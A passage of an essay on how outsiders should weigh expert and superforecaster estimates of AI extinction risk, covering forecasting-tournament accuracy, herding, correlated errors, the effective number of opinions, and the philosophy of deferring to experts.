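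Experts forecasting in their own fields were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate.

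The institute's newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, extends the comparison to forecasts that can't be scored yet. For results published in February 2026, it asked superforecasters when AI would beat their score on ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of language models with those of superforecasters and the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling their answers "bullish" and says the full report is more nuanced than the institute's summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how soon people expect AI to replace them. In 2022, experts and superforecasters both expected too little AI progress, so the panel's experts may again be wrong to expect less than the heads of AI companies do, though those executives have their own reasons to promise rapid progress.

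### Does a good record on AI progress carry over to extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. The extinction forecasts themselves are hard to score, because humanity's survival to 2100 would favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by a factor of only about 1.03.

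The disagreement about extinction mostly doesn't depend on AI's abilities, so a poor forecast of those abilities matters less than it otherwise would. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1% on the assumption that general AI would exist by 2070, still only a third of the experts' 3%. In the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. Skeptics who see AI doing mathematics sooner than they expected have learned that it is more capable than they thought, but this mostly doesn't affect their reasons for thinking that it won't kill everyone.

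The results bear more directly on the skeptics' starting assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption did badly on AI but well elsewhere. Simply predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters across the resolved questions, partly because many of those questions were about rare events that didn't happen. How much to trust the assumption on extinction depends on whether extinction by AI is more like AI progress or more like the other rare events, which is close to the original dispute.

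### Can people who copy be accurate?

A forecaster's accuracy is also weak evidence of whether they reached their view independently. In the binary model, Carol is right more often when she copies others than when she follows her own signal. Someone with a poor signal who ignores everyone else is independent but often wrong.

The tournament offers some evidence of independence on the short-range questions. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. If everyone had copied the same few people, the median would have been no better than any one of them, so the participants must have been making partly different mistakes. However, combining forecasts can't remove a mistake that most people share, and most participants underestimated AI. Their extinction forecasts can't be checked this way because nobody knows the right answer.

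Alexander partly deferred to the tournament's forecasters without hiding his own view. He had put the chance of extinction by AI at about 33%, well above the median of either group. He thought the arguments he had heard from skeptical participants were weak, but felt he should give some weight to so many skilled forecasters, so he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. Astral Codex Ten gives both figures and his reason for the change, so readers can use the 33% as his own assessment and leave out the lower figure, which already includes the other forecasters' opinions.

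## If both groups herd, do the two charges cancel out?

When Scott Alexander lowered his estimate because many skilled forecasters disagreed with him, he treated their number as evidence. Both sides in the dispute about AI do this. Believers cite the eminent people who signed the 2023 statement, and dismissers cite a profession that mostly worries about other things. If each group copied its view, neither count seems worth much, and an onlooker might decide that the two charges of herding cancel out. Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

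1. Most believers copied their view from other people.
2. Most dismissers copied theirs.
3. A copied view adds no evidence to the view it copies.
4. Copying costs each group the same share of its weight.
5. When two groups of equal weight disagree, an outsider should put the chance at about 50%.

There is little evidence that either group mostly copied its views. Clarke's survey of 91 forum users suggests that believers rely on a few forecasters for their AI timelines, and nobody seems to have asked dismissers whom they rely on. Even if both groups copied a good deal, the other premises have problems.

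### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

Suppose 2,000 machine learning researchers think the risk is small and 100 safety researchers think it is large. If they were all equally good judges and had reached their views independently, the larger group would deserve twenty times the weight. But people who read the same papers and trained in the same departments tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra person adds less evidence than the one before.

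The effective number of opinions measures this loss. For dates that people had copied, we could calculate it by counting who copied whom. A more general formula needs only r, the average correlation between people's errors. It is 0 if one person's error is no guide to another's, and 1 if everybody makes exactly the same error. A group of n people is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. The formula comes from asking how many independent people would produce an average as accurate as the group's. If the typical squared error of one estimate is v, the average of m independent estimates has a squared error of v/m. With correlated errors, the average of n estimates has a squared error of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

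It agrees with the earlier method. If a hundred people copy ten independent forecasters, with ten people copying each, the probability that two people picked at random share a source is 1/11. So r is 1/11, and the hundred opinions count as ten independent ones.

| Average correlation of errors | Worth of 100 people | Worth of 2,000 people | Most that any crowd can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 | no limit |
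| 0.01 | 50 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If both groups have a correlation of 0.1, the larger group's extra 1,900 people add less than one independent opinion. If the larger group's correlation were 0.11 and the smaller group's 0.10, the smaller group would count for slightly more. If the smaller group's correlation were 0.3, that group would count as about three opinions against the larger group's ten. Which group is more correlated therefore matters far more than which is bigger, and nobody has answered that empirical question.

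The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that the outsider gives each person the same weight. It works better for estimates that people can average than for yes-or-no verdicts. It also treats the groups separately, although they may share some errors.

The correlation is hard to measure because we don't know how wrong anyone's estimate of extinction risk is. It could be high even when answers vary widely. The safety researchers in Bensinger's survey gave answers between about 2% and 98%, but one misleading argument could still have pushed them all in the same direction and left a shared error in the average. The best substitute is to look at errors on questions whose answers we now know. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, most participants underestimated AI progress, so their errors on that subject were correlated. Nobody knows whether errors about extinction are correlated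 to the same degree.

### Does a copied opinion add anything?

The formula treats copying like any other source of shared error. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers copying in particular. He asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers carry no more weight than the guru alone, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

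Goldman supports this with probabilities. An expert's belief is evidence for a claim if she is more likely to hold it when the claim is true than when it is false. Once we know what she thinks, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so his agreement adds nothing. Somebody who follows her 80% of the time on a whim also adds nothing, because he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right. The same is true of Carol in the binary model, who adopts after two adoptions whatever her own signal is.

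The second expert can add evidence without ignoring the first. He could run his own experiment, or listen to her reasons, think of objections she had missed and find that they fail. Either way, he might have caught a mistake if she had made one.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) argues that the principle behind the guru example is not generally true, and that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One of his reasons is that people can be good at recognising experts without being experts themselves. If followers choose their leader well, their choice is evidence that she is reliable. Many people who defer on AI risk are probably like this. Someone who can't judge an argument about how AI systems learn may still notice who answers objections and who admits mistakes.

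Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013, which Zach Barnett explains and partly answers in *Belief Dependence* (2019). (He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) A cheat in a logic exam sees that Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad both have another. The count seems to be two to one, until the cheat remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth. If Chad copied blindly, it is one to one. But Lackey points out that Chad may have checked Beth's work, or at least made sure that she was good at logic, and then his agreement is some evidence for Beth's answer.

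Barnett's test for these cases is whether we could have predicted with certainty that Chad would agree with Beth. If so, his agreement adds nothing. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad never rejects her correct answers but catches half of her wrong ones. We should be 83% confident in Beth's answer alone, and 91% confident once Chad agrees. If Chad were as good as Beth and had worked alone, his agreement would raise our confidence to 96%. If he only checked that Beth was reliable and then copied her, his good opinion of her is useful to us, but once we know it, his copying adds nothing more.

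Another of Barnett's cases resembles deference in the AI dispute. Dawn asks three friends who worked separately and adopts the majority's answer. If each friend is right five times in six, Dawn is right about 93% of the time, more often than any of them. But her opinion adds no evidence for anyone who already knows what the three think. A believer who reads several respected forecasters and settles in the middle is like Dawn, and so is a researcher who goes along with most of her department. Both may be sensible and accurate, but we should leave them out of the count if we have already counted the people they consulted.

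So a copied view adds no evidence if the follower copied blindly or is in a true cascade. Agreement from other followers usually adds some evidence, but less than an independent opinion would. The amount depends on how likely they would have been to reject the leader's view if it were mistaken.

### Can people be worth one opinion without copying?

Barnett also describes two ways of telling a chicken's sex, one from how it moves its head and one from how it struts. Each is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. Dawn uses the head method and says a particular chicken is female. Millions of people use the strut method and say it is male. An outsider should be undecided, because millions of correct uses of one method provide no more evidence than one. This would be true even if the millions had each discovered the method alone and had never met.

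Each side of the AI dispute may contain many people who didn't copy a conclusion but relied on the same experience or argument, such as researchers who watched the same forecasts fail or believers who read the same argument about switching machines off. If that experience or argument is misleading, it will have misled them all.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga holds that you should give the conclusions of a peer, someone as well placed to judge as you are, the same weight as your own. Thomas Kelly rejects that view. But according to Barnett, both wrote in 2010 that extra opinions count only so far as they are independent. Elga called the point "completely uncontroversial", and Kelly wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

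Shared evidence is still different from copied conclusions. A hundred people who read an argument carefully and accept it make it unlikely that the argument contains an obvious mistake, whereas a hundred who copied its conclusion tell us nothing about it. Even careful readers can't make the premises any more probable, and how well they check the argument depends on how differently they read. *The value of independence between experts* (2024) argues that a group is less likely to accept a false hypothesis if its members examine it from a wider set of critical viewpoints. On that view, ten readers from ten disciplines might be a better check on the case for alarm, or for calm, than a hundred with the same training.

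### Does copying cost both groups equally?

Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary biologists, and he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. Critics of believers and critics of dismissers each make a similar assumption about the group they criticize. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we may treat experts as independent unless we have reason not to. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person. By that reasoning, we can't assume by default that the members of either side in the AI dispute are independent of each other.

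**Expertise** is the difference dismissers most often mention, since machine learning researchers know how AI systems work. Goldman thinks a novice can best judge experts by their record. Only a specialist can predict whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can check the prediction. Machine learning researchers have a similarly checkable record of building systems that work, which few people do by luck. That skill bears on whether present methods will lead to human-level AI and whether testing would catch dangerous behaviour. It bears much less on how a system more capable than people would behave, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Expertise also gives dismissers less support than they need, because about half the published researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more.

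Selection counts more heavily against believers than against dismissers. Almost everyone who takes a job in AI safety thinks the risk is substantial, so we could have predicted a new recruit's opinion, and by Barnett's test her agreement adds almost nothing. Her decision to join may have been a careful judgment, but an outsider would also need to know how many people met the same arguments and weren't persuaded, and most of them work elsewhere. The filter that keeps alarmed people out of machine learning is probably weaker, since most people enter that field for other reasons.

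By the same test, the views of people who changed sides deserve extra weight. In 2015 hardly anyone would have predicted that Bengio would come to fear his own field's work, so his change of mind is better evidence than the agreement of a new recruit. A safety researcher who decided after years of work that the risk was negligible would deserve the same weight. Newspapers report famous converts and ignore people who reconsidered but kept their views, so outsiders should allow for that bias.

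Money could bias both groups. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have funded studies of better drugs, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about experts with an interest in the answer. Goldman adds that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to attract funds. A novice would find that bias harder to notice, because everyone she could ask has it.

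Far more money goes into building AI than into work on its risks, which suggests that dismissers have the stronger incentive. For an individual, though, the reverse may be true. A safety researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible would have reason to look for another job, while a machine learning researcher who concluded that it was 10% could keep the same job, as many evidently do. The heads of AI companies have mixed motives, because warning that their products could end the world also advertises how powerful those products are. People who give up good jobs to issue warnings, as Hinton did, are harder to accuse of being motivated by salary, although the attention they receive is also a reward.

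*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) examines the habit of rejecting what people tell us by attributing biases to them. If I keep my own view because my opponent is biased, I need to show that I am less biased, and people notice bias in others more easily than in themselves. In the AI dispute, a believer who says that researchers are paid not to worry has to explain why the same doesn't apply to someone whose salary comes from a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

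Some dismissers say the burden of proof lies with those who predict something that has never happened. That rule can decide a debate when the evidence is inconclusive, but estimating a probability requires a starting assumption. Someone who starts at one in a thousand needs evidence of about a thousand to one to reach even odds, while someone who starts at one in ten needs only nine to one. Calling the low figure the default doesn't show that it is right, because the camps disagree about whether to compare AI with past technologies, none of which wiped us out, or with the species that lost out to more intelligent ones. If the question is what to permit, the burden may even shift the other way, just as we expect a drug company to show that its product is safe.

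Researchers who have never considered the question can't, strictly, be in a cascade, because unlike Carol they have no signal to overrule and have made no choice. Leaving them out makes the dismissers a smaller group before we apply any discount for copying. But a researcher who decides not to look because nobody around her seems worried resembles Bob when he declines to buy a signal after seeing what Ann did.

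Selection probably weakens the believers' case more, and leaving out people who never thought about the question weakens the dismissers' case more. Nobody has measured either effect, so the premise that copying weakens both cases equally is only a guess.

### What is left without the headcounts?

Even if the discounts were equal, the conclusion would not follow. Accusations of herding tend to take the form "you just believe that because your friends do". White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with an example in which he believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. His memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

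Pointing to the cause of a belief therefore doesn't by itself discredit it. "You just believe that because Hinton does" may describe a fair reason if the believer can't judge the matter and knows that Hinton can. A cause discredits a belief if it would have produced it whether or not the belief was true, as it would have if White had guessed the baby's sex by tossing a coin. Goldman applies much the same test to followers.

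Showing that a group is herding means that the number of people who agree no longer counts as evidence, but their arguments are as strong as before. Russell's point about the coffee-fetching robot is no weaker because thousands of people have repeated it without thinking, and the same goes for LeCun's reply about safeguards. Outsiders who were judging by the number of people on each side then have to examine the arguments or find a better way to judge without doing so.

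Herding does affect the arguments indirectly. As Sempere noted, a community that looks mainly for reasons on one side will pass on a lopsided selection of them. People who say that nobody has refuted a case in twenty years are also relying on a count of people, in this instance the critics who tried and failed. That count is weak evidence if few competent people tried.

An outsider who ignores both headcounts should go back to her starting assumption and whatever other evidence she has, not to 50%. Suppose two gurus disagree about whether a certain lottery ticket will win, and each has a thousand followers. Someone who ignores all of them should put the chance at one in however many tickets there are. Giving 50% to every disputed claim would also be contradictory, because AI, a pandemic and nuclear war can't each have a 50% chance of being the first thing to wipe out humanity.

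Treating the two sides as equally good judges doesn't produce 50% either. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The simple average is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer to multiply the two odds, take the square root and convert back to a probability, which gives about 1.7%. An outsider who gives the camps equal weight could defend either number.

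Either number could also justify action. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone now alive, a 1% chance would amount to about 80 million expected deaths, and a measure that reduced the chance by a tenth would save eight million lives on average. At 0.0001%, the lowest answer a skeptic gave at the end of the collaboration, there would be about 8,000 expected deaths, and many existing dangers would deserve the money first. Whether a measure is worthwhile also depends on its cost and how well it would work. An outsider who concludes from the herding charges that the experts cancel each other out still has to decide whether her own estimate is nearer to 1% or to 0.0001%.

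### Should outsiders form their own view?

Gregory Lewis, who has worked on catastrophic biological risks, thinks they mostly shouldn't. He defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, according to which your confidence in almost any claim should reflect the balance of opinion among people who judge such things at least as well as you do. Your own conviction should count for no more than any one of theirs.

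Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have told each other everything they noticed. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, should settle on 60%, because he has no reason to favour either. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because Adam's opinion isn't more accurate for being his own.

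He also argues that averaging removes errors. If people's guesses are independent, the average of ten is about three times as accurate as one guess, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. Correlation between guesses reduces the effective number of opinions, and with it this benefit. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a hundred guesses is only about three times as accurate as one, and a million guesses would barely improve on that. A threefold gain is still large, so there is still a case for modesty when errors are correlated, but consulting a few people who differ from each other gets us most of the gain.

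It is harder to decide whom to defer to. Median estimates of AI risk run from 0.38% among the tournament's superforecasters to 10% among published researchers and 20% or 30% among safety researchers. The groups were asked different questions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lewis admits that such cases are difficult. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was possible, while the physicists building one knew that it was.

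Another of his examples is even closer to the AI dispute. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who have spent longest on the arguments for God, are theists. Lewis largely discounts the specialists' view because people who already believe are more likely to choose the specialty. A modest outsider could discount AI safety researchers in the same way. But to decide how much, she would have to know something about why people enter the field and how good their arguments are, and she would then be forming her own view. Lewis grants that the exercise starts to look like that, but he still thinks it would be a better use of her time than trying to master the subject.

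Yudkowsky, supposedly the believers' guru, objects to modesty and has written that it owes some of its popularity to feelings about status and self-doubt. But he adds that people should discuss an idea as if it had no author before commenting on the psychology of those who hold it, which is a good rule for the herding dispute too.

A more serious objection is that a community in which everyone defers will learn nothing new. If Ann had waited to see what others thought, the queue in the binary model would never have had any evidence. Lewis accepts this. Someone has to build models and make guesses, even if most of them are wrong, and he thinks the people who do this are useful partly because they don't all follow the consensus. *The value of independence between experts* criticises an assumption about how groups reason in the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's proof that independent thinking makes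 a group of experts more reliable, but it reaches much the same conclusion with a different argument.

Modesty and independence conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different tasks. An official deciding how much to spend on AI safety should act on the best combined estimate, corrected for shared errors as far as possible. A researcher filling in a survey helps that official more by reporting her independent impression, which Lewis also thinks is usually the more useful figure to make public. Respondents to the AI Impacts question give a single probability and have to decide for themselves whether to report their independent impression or their considered view.
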